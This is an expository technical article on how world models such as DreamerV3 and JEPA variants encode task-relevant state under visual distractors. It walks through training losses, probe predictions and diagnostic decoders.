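# Testing whether world models keep track of task-relevant state under visual distractions

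## World models, task-relevant state and visual distractions

A world model is a learned model that turns an observation, usually an image, into a compact internal description and predicts how that description changes when an agent acts. This description, called the latent state or latent, is a vector of numbers, or a set of vectors, that represents the current situation. A robot or a game-playing program can use the model to plan by comparing the predicted outcomes of actions before it carries one out. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) point out in *Predictive Closure* that a feature missing from the latent cannot inform planning, however accurate the model's predictions are.

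Images also contain much that a given task does not need, such as passing clouds, the colour of a wall or a second robot working nearby. Researchers call these distractors. They can use up capacity in the latent or make its encoding of task-relevant variables less precise, and several kinds of test check whether the latent still encodes those variables.

### A dot on a moving background

In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) built one of the simplest worlds in which the problem arises. A single dot moves on a unit square, each action is a change in the dot's coordinates, and the background is random noise or a photograph. Suppose the background were instead a playing video and the agent had to move the dot to a target. The agent would need the dot's position, which takes two numbers, but a 64 by 64 colour image consists of 12,288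 numbers, nearly all of them about the video.

An encoder $e$ maps the image $o_t$ at time $t$ to an encoded latent, $z_t = e(o_t)$. A dynamics model $g$ takes this latent and an action $a_t$ and outputs a predicted latent for the next time step, $\hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t)$. Feeding each predicted latent back into $g$ with the next action gives an open-loop rollout, a chain of predictions that uses no new images. If the model works, the rollout tracks where the dot would go.

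To choose actions the agent needs a goal. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models*, encode an image of the desired outcome as $z_g$, roll out a candidate sequence of $T$ actions and give it the cost

$$c = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

The cross-entropy method searches by drawing many candidate action sequences, keeping those with the lowest cost, drawing new ones near them and repeating. In the planner from *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent then executes only the first action, encodes the new image and plans again. The cost is a distance between latents, so anything the latents contain can affect it, including the video.

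### DreamerV3 and the recurrent state-space model

Reconstruction-based models learn partly by redrawing their input image from the latent. The main example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied to more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model:

$$
\begin{aligned}
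\text{Sequence model:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{Posterior (encoder):}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\\
\text{Prior (dynamics predictor):}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{Image decoder:}\quad & \hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ summarises earlier latents and actions, but not the current image. The posterior infers $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the current image, while the prior predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. Open-loop rollouts use the prior because they have no images. In the dot world, $h_t$ can carry the position expected from the last position and action, and the posterior can correct it. The full latent is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of DreamerV3 in which this latent has 1,536 numbers, 512 for $h_t$ and 1,024 for $z_t$. Two further heads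 predict the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues.

Training minimises, summed over time, $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$, where

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\bigl(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)) \,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\bigr)\\
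\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} &= \max\bigl(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\Vert\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line favours latents from which the model can reconstruct the image and predict the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between posterior and prior, and sg (stop-gradient) treats a quantity as a constant during training. $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ pulls the prior towards the posterior, while $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$, at a tenth of the weight, makes the posterior easier to predict by pulling it towards the prior. Because of the maximum with 1, both terms stop affecting training once the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits. Without that floor, the model could learn latents that are trivial to predict because they contain little information about the image.

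DreamerV3 picks actions with a second network, the actor, rather than searching over action sequences when it acts. The actor learns from rollouts of predicted latents, with a critic that estimates future reward, and takes the latent directly as input in the real environment. A defect in the latent can therefore affect behaviour through both the actor's training data and its input.

### Joint-embedding predictive architectures

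A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has no image decoder. Yann LeCun proposed the design in 2022. The model predicts the latent of the next image, and its loss, in the form that Levy and colleagues give but with the action added, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{JEPA}} = \mathbb E\,\bigl\lVert g(e(o_t), a_t) - e(o_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal R(e(o_t)).$$

Because the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target, it could reduce the first term to zero by mapping every image to the same vector. The regulariser $\mathcal R$ prevents this collapse by pushing the latents towards a chosen spread-out distribution. DINO-WM, the model that Toso and colleagues set out to improve, instead avoids collapse by using a frozen, pretrained DINOv2 image encoder and learning only the dynamics.

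The prediction term does not determine which coordinate of the latent holds what, as *Social-JEPA* (2026) argues. If a model has zero prediction error, its encoder's output $z$ can be replaced by $Az$ for any invertible matrix $A$. The error stays zero if the new predictor undoes $A$, predicts, and applies $A$ again. A regulariser narrows the choice of $A$, but one that pushes the latents towards an isotropic Gaussian still permits every rotation. The dot's horizontal position may therefore be spread over a hundred coordinates, and two training runs may spread it differently, so inspecting individual coordinates reveals very little.

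The families also differ in what their losses require the model to encode. A model trained with a decoder must encode enough information to redraw the frame, including the distracting video. A JEPA can leave some information out, and what it leaves out depends on details of its training objective.

### What counts as task-relevant

Task-relevant state is the set of variables needed to predict or choose what matters for a stated task. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) formally splits the true state of the environment into a task-relevant part and an irrelevant part, $s_t = (s_t^+, s_t^-)$. It requires that the reward depend only on $s_t^+$ and the action, and that the next $s^+$ depend only on the current $s^+$ and the action. The image shows both parts. In the dot world, $s^+$ holds the positions of the dot and the target, and $s^-$ holds the video frame.

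The second condition includes variables that never appear in the reward but help predict those that do. Levy and colleagues use the example of a traffic light and a waiting cyclist. If a task depends on what the cyclist does next, and the light determines that, then the light belongs to $s^+$, even if nobody can predict its next change. The split also depends on the task. Shen and colleagues stress that the same object can be the target under one instruction and a distractor under another.

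It is tempting to equate relevant content with whatever the agent can control, or whatever a model can predict. Zhang and colleagues treat these as three separate axes. A component is predictable if past states and actions determine its future values, controllable if its next value depends on the agent's action, and relevant if it affects the reward. (For the last axis the table below uses the wider definition of Kim and colleagues, which lets in the traffic light.)

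| Part of the image | Predictable | Controllable | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, in a task of catching a ball in it | yes | yes | yes |
| Ball in the same task | largely | only through the cup | yes |
| Fixed target that an arm must reach | yes | no | yes |
| Traffic light that governs a cyclist | no | no | yes, if the cyclist is |
| Background video played in order | largely | no | no |
| Background frames drawn at random | no | no | no |
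| Floor colours that an irrelevant action reshuffles | no | yes, in their timing | no |

The last row comes from *CIG* (2026), a study of exploration in which a "drop" action, irrelevant to the task, fills the visible floor with new random colours. An agent that seeks out whatever it cannot predict could repeat this action indefinitely.

Several methods nonetheless use controllability as a test of task relevance. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which learns without rewards, divides the latent into a controllable and an uncontrollable part and uses only the controllable part for control. The paper acknowledges that this works for background pixels but not for things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object that blocks the view. An earlier method, Denoised MDP, counted information as useful only if it was both controllable and tied to reward. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations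 for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) objects that this method tends to overlook uncontrolled factors that may still influence the reward. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) separates controllability from reward relevance by using four groups of latent variables. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and the model predicts reward from the two reward-relevant groups.

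The ball-in-cup task shows how a poor proxy for relevance can hurt performance. The default model of Zhang and colleagues selects image regions by whether they reveal the agent's action and whether they stay consistent over time, and a swinging ball does poorly on both criteria. With random video frames in the background, the agent's average return on this task was 98. It rose to 303 when reward prediction also guided the selection, still far below the 948 that the default model reached on a clean background. Returns are only indirect evidence about what a latent state represents, but the improvement suggests that reward carried information about relevance that the other two signals lacked in this task.

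### Keeping and dropping

A good latent must keep the task-relevant variables, meaning that their values can be recovered from it. It must also discard the other variables, or at least encode them so that the agent can ignore them when choosing actions.

A planner can ignore the background even when the latent encodes it, so finding the background in a latent does not prove that it harms planning. Suppose the latent stores the dot's position $p$ and the background $b$ in separate coordinates. The planning cost is then $\lVert \hat p_T - p_g \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat b_T - b_g \rVert^2$. If the predicted background does not depend on the actions, the second term is the same for every candidate sequence and does not affect the planner's choice. The background harms planning when the encoder mixes position and background, so that a new background shifts the coordinates that carry position, or when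 errors in predicting the video cause errors in the predicted path of the dot.

Measurements confirm that the two demands come apart. Zhang and colleagues built a test world, NoisyShape, in which a geometric figure appears on random video frames. The agent's actions change its colour, shape and size, while its position jumps at random at every step. The designers therefore count position as irrelevant; since the rewards in this world are pure noise, that is a stipulation about what actions can change and has nothing to do with any task. They then tried to recover each attribute from the latents:

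| Model | Shape, encoded latent (chance 25%) | Shape, after 15 predicted steps | Size, encoded latent (chance 33%) | Position error (chance 0.071) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 69.4% | 29.0% | 98.9% | 0.006 |
| DreamerV3 with a separate background stream | 40.0% | 25.0% | 51.6% | 0.068 |
| STARWM | 99.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0.066 |

DreamerV3 keeps size but fails to drop position, which it encodes almost exactly. The variant in the second row sends part of the image to the decoder through a separate stream. It drops position nearly to chance level, but also loses much of the information about shape and size. Judged only by whether the distractor was removed, this variant would rank above plain DreamerV3.

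### Kinds of distraction

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) defines visual distractions as variations in the input that are irrelevant to the task. It adds video backgrounds, random object colours and changes of camera position to a standard set of simulated control tasks. Each distraction can stay fixed within an episode or change during it.

Whether the distraction is present in training matters a great deal. When it appears only at test time, the encoder must process pixels unlike any in its training data. Toso and colleagues tested DINO-WM in this way on a maze task. It reached the goal in 80% of 50 episodes with the familiar background and in 48% with a strongly coloured gradient. With moving dots in the scene it reached the goal in 78%, a difference of one episode, so this experiment is weak evidence about moving distractors. Colour changes can be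 milder than background changes. The best agents that Stone and colleagues trained on clean scenes had no world model. They lost half their score when colours moved about 0.6 of the way along the difficulty scale, whereas an unfamiliar background had the same effect when it made up less than a tenth of the blend.

When the training data includes distractions, the model could have learned to ignore them, so a failure points more to the learning objective or the architecture than to unfamiliar pixels. It then matters how the distraction changes over time. A background can stay fixed within an episode and differ between episodes, as in one condition of the dot experiments; researchers call such a property a slow feature. A background video can play in sequence, so that each frame helps predict the next, or its frames can appear in random order, which removes the predictability but keeps the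 clutter.

Results for one ordering of a distracting video's frames do not carry over to another. On a walking task, Zhang and colleagues measured a return of 936 for R2-Dreamer, a Dreamer variant without an image decoder, when the video played in sequence, and 158 when its frames appeared at random. DreamerV3's return instead rose from 327 to 517. The sequential runs lasted three million steps and the random runs one million. The shorter training may explain some of R2-Dreamer's loss but is unlikely to explain DreamerV3's gain.

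Moving objects that resemble the target are harder to ignore than scenery because they follow the same laws of motion as the target. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) placed recordings of a similar robot behind the controlled one. The recorded robot moves plausibly but does not respond to actions. Shen and colleagues varied the amount of distraction. They cut target-like objects out of other episodes, recoloured them and pasted between zero and eight into each scene, leaving the task, the actions and the target's path unchanged. Training existing models at the same level of distraction did not reliably restore their performance. With eight distractors, they kept on average 42.0% of their success rate without distractors. Shen and colleagues' own model, whose encoder receives a verbal description of the target, kept 83.8%. That encoder had also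 trained on pairs of cluttered and clean images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the description.

### Four ways to examine a latent

Researchers can turn the latent back into an image with either the model's own decoder or a diagnostic decoder, a network that they train after freezing the world model. They can train a probe, a small model that predicts a known variable, such as the dot's position, from frozen latents. They can encode a matched pair, two images of the same underlying state that differ only in a distractor, and measure the distance between their latents. In an intervention test, they change the latent or the input and measure the effect on the model's predictions or the agent's actions.

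## How the training objective decides what the latent keeps

Some information in the latent lowers the training loss, and the rest has no effect on it. We can therefore use the loss to predict which variables a probe should recover before training the probe. These predictions can be wrong, because a model may also learn things that its loss does not require, but they give us something to compare the probe's results against.

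### Reconstruction and object size

Suppose the image decoder outputs a Gaussian with the same fixed variance for every pixel. The reconstruction term $-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ is then, apart from constants, proportional to the squared error summed over the image. For a 64 by 64 image that sum is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{img}} = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} \lVert \hat o_{t,i} - o_{t,i} \rVert^2 .$$

A pixel reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, so a region affects the loss in proportion to its area and its average reconstruction error.

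In NoisyShape, the test world of Zhang and colleagues, a small circle covers about 129 of the 4,096 pixels (3.14%) and a small triangle about 53 (1.30%). If each wrongly drawn pixel adds 1 to the loss, leaving out the circle adds 129. The background fills the other 3,967 pixels, so a latent that lets the decoder remove 3.3% of the background's error lowers the loss as much as one that lets it draw the circle perfectly. For the triangle, 1.3% is enough. The training objective's tendency to favour whatever covers most of the frame is called reconstruction bias.

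Reconstruction penalises mistakes in some properties of the object more than in others. A decoder that draws the small circle in entirely the wrong place gets 258 pixels wrong, 129 where the circle should be and 129 where it should not. Drawing it at medium size gets 288 wrong, and drawing it in the wrong colour gets 129 wrong. Confusing it with a small square gets only 47 wrong, because the square fits inside the circle and covers 82 of its pixels. A probe should therefore recover position, size and colour more easily than shape, and should also recover a good deal about the background. DreamerV3's encoded latents in NoisyShape fit this pattern, with position and size nearly exact and shape at 69.4%.

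The KL terms matter as well as area, because they limit what the posterior can add to the prior's prediction. *MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in terms of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Training the decoder raises a lower bound on $I(s_t; o_t)$, the information that the full latent $s_t$ holds about the image $o_t$. Training also lowers the KL divergence, which is an upper bound on $I(s_t; o_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, the part of that information which the previous latent and action do not already supply. *MInCo* calls the opposition between these two terms an information conflict. The latent can keep information that the past already predicts without raising the KL divergence, so the conflict is mild when the background is still. A moving background keeps bringing in new content, and storing it in the latent improves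 reconstruction but raises the KL divergence.

The KL terms therefore penalise encoding a fixed background once, at the start of an episode, and a randomly redrawn one at every step, so a reconstruction-based model may encode random frames less fully than a still picture or a predictable video. That would fit DreamerV3's higher return on the walking task when the video's frames appeared at random, although the return does not measure what the latent contained.

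### Latent prediction and slow features

A JEPA has no decoder, so large areas of the image have no automatic advantage. Its weakness is for features that stay constant over time. Suppose each episode has its own fixed background, and let $b$ be a list of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers read off that background, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Consider an encoder that outputs only these numbers, $e(o_t) = b$, and a dynamics model that ignores the action and returns its input, $g(z, a) = z$.

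*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* works out the loss of this pair under VICReg, a training objective with one prediction term and two terms against collapse:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Prediction:}\quad & \lVert g(e(o_t), a_t) - e(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 = \lVert b - b \rVert^2 = 0\\
\text{Variance:}\quad & \max(0,\ \kappa - \sigma) = 0 \quad \text{if } \sigma \ge \kappa\\
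\text{Covariance:}\quad & \operatorname{Cov}(b_j, b_k) = 0 \quad \text{for } j \ne k
\end{aligned}
$$

The variance term penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation across a training batch falls below a threshold $\kappa$. A batch contains many episodes and therefore many backgrounds, so the latents vary enough to avoid this penalty. The covariance term penalises coordinates that vary together, but the coordinates of $b$ are uncorrelated apart from sampling noise. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the latent contains no information about the dot. A regulariser that pushes latents towards an isotropic Gaussian does not exclude this encoder either, since $b$ already has that distribution. All these terms measure how the latents vary across the batch, regardless of what causes the variation.

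The argument proves that the loss permits such an encoder, not that training will produce one. An encoder that outputs suitable functions of the dot's position could also reach zero loss, because the actions determine where the dot goes. But its dynamics model would have to learn how actions move the dot, which copying a background doesn't require. The paper's hypothesis is that training produces the encoder that is easier to learn, and its JEPAs did fail on fixed backgrounds in the moving-dot experiments.

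The background must also differ between episodes. If every training episode shares one background, $b$ is the same across the whole batch and the variance term penalises it. DINO-WM fails when a maze's background changes at test time, and Toso and colleagues cite slow features as one explanation. But DINO-WM's encoder is frozen, so the prediction loss cannot have shaped it. Their other explanation fits this case better. The encoder was pretrained without actions, so its features describe the whole picture, including parts that don't matter for control.

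When the background is redrawn at every frame, the shortcut stops working. The encoder now outputs $b_t$, and $b_{t+1}$ is independent of everything that $g$ receives. The best prediction is the mean, zero, which leaves an expected error of

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert b_{t+1} - 0 \rVert^2 = D\sigma^2 .$$

When the background is redrawn at every frame, each latent coordinate that encodes it adds $\sigma^2$ to the prediction error, where $\sigma$ is the coordinate's standard deviation. A coordinate that encodes the dot's position can add none. Shrinking $\sigma$ would reduce the error but raise the variance term. A probe on a JEPA should therefore recover the dot's position but not the background in this case, and the background but not the dot's position when the background is fixed.

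A video played in order lies between these cases, as do simple moving objects, because a dynamics model that learns their motion can predict them fairly well. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) replaced the image decoder of Dreamer, DreamerV3's predecessor, with a loss that trains the model to predict a future image's latent, as computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. On plain backgrounds, the agent eventually matched Dreamer on three control tasks. With coloured balls bouncing around the background, it stayed near its initial performance on all three. Li suggests that the model lowered its loss by encoding the balls' motion. This is plausible, but the returns alone cannot establish it.

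One proposed remedy is to give the model differences between successive images. These cancel a fixed background, but they also cancel a fixed target.

### Predicting the action

Inverse dynamics means inferring an action from its effect. A small network $\phi$ receives two successive latents and predicts the action between them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{inv}} = \lVert \phi(e(o_t), e(o_{t+1})) - a_t \rVert^2 .$$

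In the dot world, the action is the difference between two positions, so a latent that contains the position brings this loss close to zero. Encoding the background does not help reduce the loss, whether the background is fixed, plays in order or changes at random. A probe should therefore recover the controlled object from the latent, but little of the background.

Relevant objects that the agent does not move also have no effect on the inverse-dynamics loss. In a three-dot variant of the moving-dot world, a linear probe on an encoder trained with this loss located the controlled dot with an error of 0.035, on a square one unit wide. For a stationary dot the error was 0.272, barely better than the 0.289 from always guessing the centre. A JEPA trained with VICReg showed the opposite pattern, with errors of 0.277 for the controlled dot and 0.066 for the stationary one.

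An encoder trained only on inverse dynamics could discard a property that the agent controls, such as shape in NoisyShape. There, one action enlarges the figure or, if the figure is already at its largest, replaces it with a small figure of the next shape. Another action reverses the sequence. The encoder can identify which of the two actions the agent took from the change in size alone, because small to medium, medium to large and large to small all result from the first action, and the opposite changes result from the second.

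The loss also relies on actions having an immediate visible effect. Zhang and colleagues delayed the effects by one, two or four steps and measured the share of their model's attention that fell on the object. Attention here means the weights with which the model selects image regions. The share dropped from 0.85 to between 0.35 and 0.44. Shifting the loss to the pair of images in which the effect appears brought the share back above 0.7.

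### Contrast between moments

Contrastive losses train an encoder to distinguish an image that belongs with the current one from images that do not. The version in STARWM compares the next image with one random image from the batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ctr}} = -\ln \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\frac{u_t^\top u_{t+1}}{\tau}\right) - \ln \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(-\frac{u_t^\top \tilde u}{\tau}\right).$$

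Here $u_t$ is a learned projection of the features at time $t$, $\tilde u$ is the projection for the random image, and $\tau$ sets the scale. Most random images come from other episodes, so encoding anything that stays the same within an episode and differs between episodes lowers the loss. A single such feature may be enough, because picking the right image out of $N$ candidates takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Once the latent holds those bits, encoding further variables hardly lowers the loss.

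A fixed target fits that description, but so does a coherent background video. In the Reacher task, an arm must touch a stationary disc. STARWM's return was 690 with random background frames and 391 with sequential video, despite three times as much training on the video. Adding reward prediction raised the 391 to 789, and DreamerV3, whose decoder has to reconstruct the disc, reached 881. The 391 is an average of only three runs, which differed widely. The explanation is also incomplete, because in a related test world sequential video made a fixed object's position nearly unrecoverable from the latents but left its colour recoverable.

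Li's own method uses a more demanding contrast. The model must match its latent and the coming actions to the right patches of a future image:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n} \ln \frac{\exp\bigl(c_t^\top W\, e_{m,n}(o_{t+k})\bigr)}{\sum_{j} \exp\bigl(c_t^\top W\, e_{m,n}(o_j)\bigr)}, \qquad c_t = [s_t, a_{t:t+k}],$$

where $e_{m,n}$ is the encoder's output for one of $M \times N$ patches, $W$ is a learned matrix and $j$ runs over the candidate images in the batch. With natural video in the background, this model outperformed both Dreamer and the latent-prediction variant on all three tasks, averaged over three runs each. With bouncing balls it matched or exceeded Dreamer on two of the three.

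The latent could still have contained background information despite these gains. Li derives the method from the reconstruction term. Subtracting $\ln p(o_t)$, which does not depend on the latent, turns the expected value of $\ln p(o_t \mid s_t)$ into the mutual information between latent and image. Training with the contrastive loss maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the latent and future images. Information about a background video counts towards this quantity and can help to identify the right patch, so a probe might well find the video in the latents of a successful agent.

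Negative examples can also cause a problem early in training. Sun and colleagues point out that a simulated cheetah may hold the same pose for several steps, so a contrastive loss pushes apart images of the same state. MInCo instead uses SimSiam, a method without negatives that shifts each image in two random ways and pulls the two encodings together. Both versions show the same background, so this term doesn't encourage the encoder to discard it. MInCo's other losses must do that through a KL term whose weight increases during training, inverse dynamics, and reward prediction. Sun and colleagues report better control than earlier methods under moving backgrounds, but that result comes from all these losses combined.

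### Reward and similar behaviour

Reward prediction, with the loss $-\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, is the only objective discussed so far that refers to the task. Kim and colleagues note that accurate reward prediction should in principle be enough to train the agent, but that rewards alone are a poor and noisy signal for learning from images. Suppose the reward is 1 when the dot is at the target and 0 otherwise. Until the dot first reaches the target, always predicting 0 is perfectly accurate, so the latent need not encode the dot at all.

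The reward signal is much more useful when rewards are frequent and informative. On a task that involves swinging up a pole attached to a cart, with sequential video in the background, STARWM's attention settled near the ends of the track. Adding reward prediction moved it to the cart and pole, and the return rose from 308 to 771. But on a finger-spinning task with the same kind of background, the return fell from 465 to 391 when reward prediction was added.

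Bisimulation uses reward to define when two states are equivalent. It places states close together if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar futures:

$$d(z, z') = |r(z) - r(z')| + \gamma\, W_1\bigl(P(\cdot \mid z), P(\cdot \mid z')\bigr).$$

$P$ gives the distribution of next states under the agent's current policy, $W_1$ measures the distance between two such distributions, and $\gamma < 1$ is a discount factor. Training makes distances between latents match $d$. Two images with the dot in the same place and different backgrounds have the same rewards and futures, so their distance should be zero. The same definition also gives two positions a distance of zero if the current policy never earns a reward from either, even if a better policy would need to tell them apart.

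Toso and colleagues leave out the reward term so that one model can serve many tasks. Writing $w$ for the latent of their additional encoder, their loss compares pairs of states:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{bisim}} = \mathbb E\Bigl(\lVert w_t - w'_t \rVert - \gamma\,\lVert g(w_t, a_t) - g(w'_t, a'_t) \rVert\Bigr)^2 .$$

They argue that similarity of transitions is enough to define a useful equivalence, but acknowledge that mapping every state to one point also minimises the loss. This collapse is the only exact solution if the dynamics model is perfect and the next states are among the states compared. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two latents. At zero loss, every distance equals $\gamma$ times the distance between the next latents, so it is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Then $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta$, so $\Delta = 0$.

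In the dot world, two dots that receive the same action stay the same distance apart unless one hits a wall, and the difference between two fixed backgrounds also stays constant. Without rewards, the loss therefore shrinks differences in both position and background. The model trained with this loss still handled changed backgrounds in the maze better than DINO-WM, so some other part of its training or architecture must have kept different positions distinct in the latent.

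### From separate latents to masks

A 2021 theoretical analysis by Rakelly and colleagues, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, showed that neither contrast between states nor inverse dynamics is a reliable objective for control on its own. Predicting future states was the most robust of the three objectives analysed, but it makes the latent retain anything correlated over time. Designers have therefore combined losses and looked for ways to stop them from interfering with each other.

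Three designs split the latent into parts. Task Informed Abstractions (2021) trained two world models that together reconstructed the image, with an adversarial loss that kept reward information out of one of them. That model was meant to absorb the distractions, which is difficult when rewards are sparse. Denoised MDPs (2022) also needed rewards, because it sorted information by both controllability and relevance to reward. Iso-Dream (2022) used inverse dynamics to separate controllable from uncontrollable changes, and separately predicted how each would evolve.

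Zhang and colleagues object that in all three designs the decoder still pushes the shared representation to preserve the whole image, while another loss is meant to sort its contents. On the walking task with sequential video backgrounds, they measured returns of 93 for Denoised MDPs and 98 for Iso-Dream's successor, compared with 327 for plain DreamerV3. They ran both methods with the recommended default settings, so tuning for these backgrounds might have narrowed the gap.

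Later designs restrict what the decoder must reconstruct. Segmentation Dreamer, by Kim and colleagues, blacks out everything in the target image except regions that a person has marked as relevant. A segmentation model can learn to produce these masks from one to ten annotated examples. The input image stays unmasked, so the agent needs no masks after training. In the small-circle example, the 3,967 background pixels become black and trivial to predict, so encoding the original background no longer reduces the loss. The loss still weights relevant objects by area, so a large circle of 870 pixels counts 16 times as much as a small triangle. Someone must also know what is relevant. If the designer of a driving task does not mark the traffic light as relevant, the reconstruction loss does not reward encoding it.

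*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) learns the mask and applies it before the image reaches the encoder. A small network predicts from the previous latent how much of each image patch to let through, and the decoder reconstructs only the masked image. One loss penalises the mask's average openness. With only this loss and reconstruction, the mask would close completely, since that incurs no openness penalty and leaves a blank image that is trivial to reconstruct. *TaskSense* therefore adds an inverse dynamics loss, which keeps patches open if they reveal the action. This loss does not keep a fixed target visible, so that depends on the reward signal. An object that appears suddenly in a closed region may also be missed, because the mask is computed before the current image arrives.

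STARWM uses different objectives to select image regions and to encode their content. Inverse dynamics and temporal contrast train an attention map over an 8 by 8 grid, and reconstruction trains the latent to describe the selected regions. The latent can therefore retain shape, which inverse dynamics alone does not require. A second stream handles the background and is not used in rollouts. Stop-gradients prevent the decoder and the dynamics model from changing the attention map. When Zhang and colleagues removed the stop-gradients, the return on a running task with random frames fell from 466 to 182. The entropy of one attention map rose from 0.15 to 4.15, where 4.16 means equal attention to all 64 cells. They attribute this to the reconstruction error, which is plausible, although the change also let gradients from the dynamics model reach the attention map.

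The attention map can miss task-relevant objects when the losses that train it don't reward tracking them. On CALVIN, a dataset of robot manipulation in realistic scenes, moving blocks received 6.1 times the attention expected for their area. Blocks at rest, which the robot may have to pick up next, received 1.5 times the expected attention, less than the 2.0 times they would get from another frame's attention map.

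### Predictions for a probe

The table gives the probe result to expect on encoded latents if the named loss dominated training. A "weak" result can still be better than chance, because an encoder can pass on information that no loss requires. In the three-dot world, a probe on an encoder with random weights located the controlled dot with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.304 for always guessing the centre.

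| Objective | Distractor | Predicted probe result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Fixed background or sequential video | Background strong; position and size of objects strong; shape of small objects weak |
| Reconstruction | Frames redrawn at random | As above, with the background less complete |
| Latent prediction | Background fixed within an episode, different between episodes | Background strong; moving objects weak |
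| Latent prediction | Frames redrawn at random | Controlled object strong; background weak |
| Latent prediction | Sequential video or predictably moving objects | Distractor strong; controlled object uncertain |
| Inverse dynamics | Anything that actions do not affect | Controlled object strong; distractor, fixed targets and passive objects weak |
| Temporal contrast | Frames redrawn at random | Fixed target strong; passively moving objects weak |
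| Temporal contrast | Sequential video | Video strong; fixed target uncertain |
| Reward prediction | Anything unrelated to reward | Variables that change the reward strong if rewards are frequent; everything weak if they are rare |
| Bisimulation with reward | Anything unrelated to reward | Differences that affect future reward strong; background weak |
| Reconstruction of masked images | Anything outside the mask | Large objects inside the mask strong; background and any omitted relevant object weak |

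## Decoding latent states back into images

A probe can only test for variables that a researcher has labelled in advance. An image decoded from the latent may also show things that nobody thought to measure, such as a leftover background or a block at the wrong angle. DreamerV3 already has an image decoder, but for a JEPA, researchers have to train one afterwards. The images then depend on that decoder and its training data as well as on the latent.

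### Training a diagnostic decoder

The procedure starts with freezing the world model, so that training the decoder cannot change the latents. Researchers run the encoder over recorded images, store each latent with the image it came from, and train a decoder $D$ to minimise

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert D(e(o_t)) - o_t \rVert^2$$

while the encoder $e$ stays fixed. They then test the decoder on episodes that its training data did not include.

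In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained decoders of this kind for LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns its encoder and dynamics together from images. The decoders turn each latent, a vector of 192 numbers, into a 224 by 224 colour image. This is the same vector that the dynamics model predicts and the planner compares with the goal. Decoding an earlier layer of the encoder could show details that this vector no longer contains.

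Holding out whole episodes matters because successive frames are almost identical. A decoder trained on frames 100 and 102 of an episode can draw frame 101 with little information from the latent. Bansal and colleagues' results on Push-T, a task in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block to a fixed target position, are consistent with this problem. The decoder's mean squared error was $6.78 \times 10^{-4}$ on held-out frames from the stored data and nearly twice that, $1.28 \times 10^{-3}$, on 256 fresh frames.

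A decoder that works on encoded latents can also draw predicted ones. Bansal and colleagues put three images side by side for each time step:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Actual:}\quad & o_t\\
\text{Re-encoded:}\quad & D(e(o_t))\\
\text{Imagined:}\quad & D(\hat z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

They attribute any difference between the actual and re-encoded images to the decoder, and any further difference in the imagined image to the world model's predictions. The first attribution is too strong, because if the encoder had dropped the block's angle, the re-encoded image would be blurred however good the decoder was. This hardly affects how we judge the predictions, but it matters a great deal for finding out what the latent contains. The second attribution also needs care, because the decoder was trained only on encoded latents. A predicted latent may lie in a region of the latent space outside that training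 data, and the decoded image may be poor for that reason alone.

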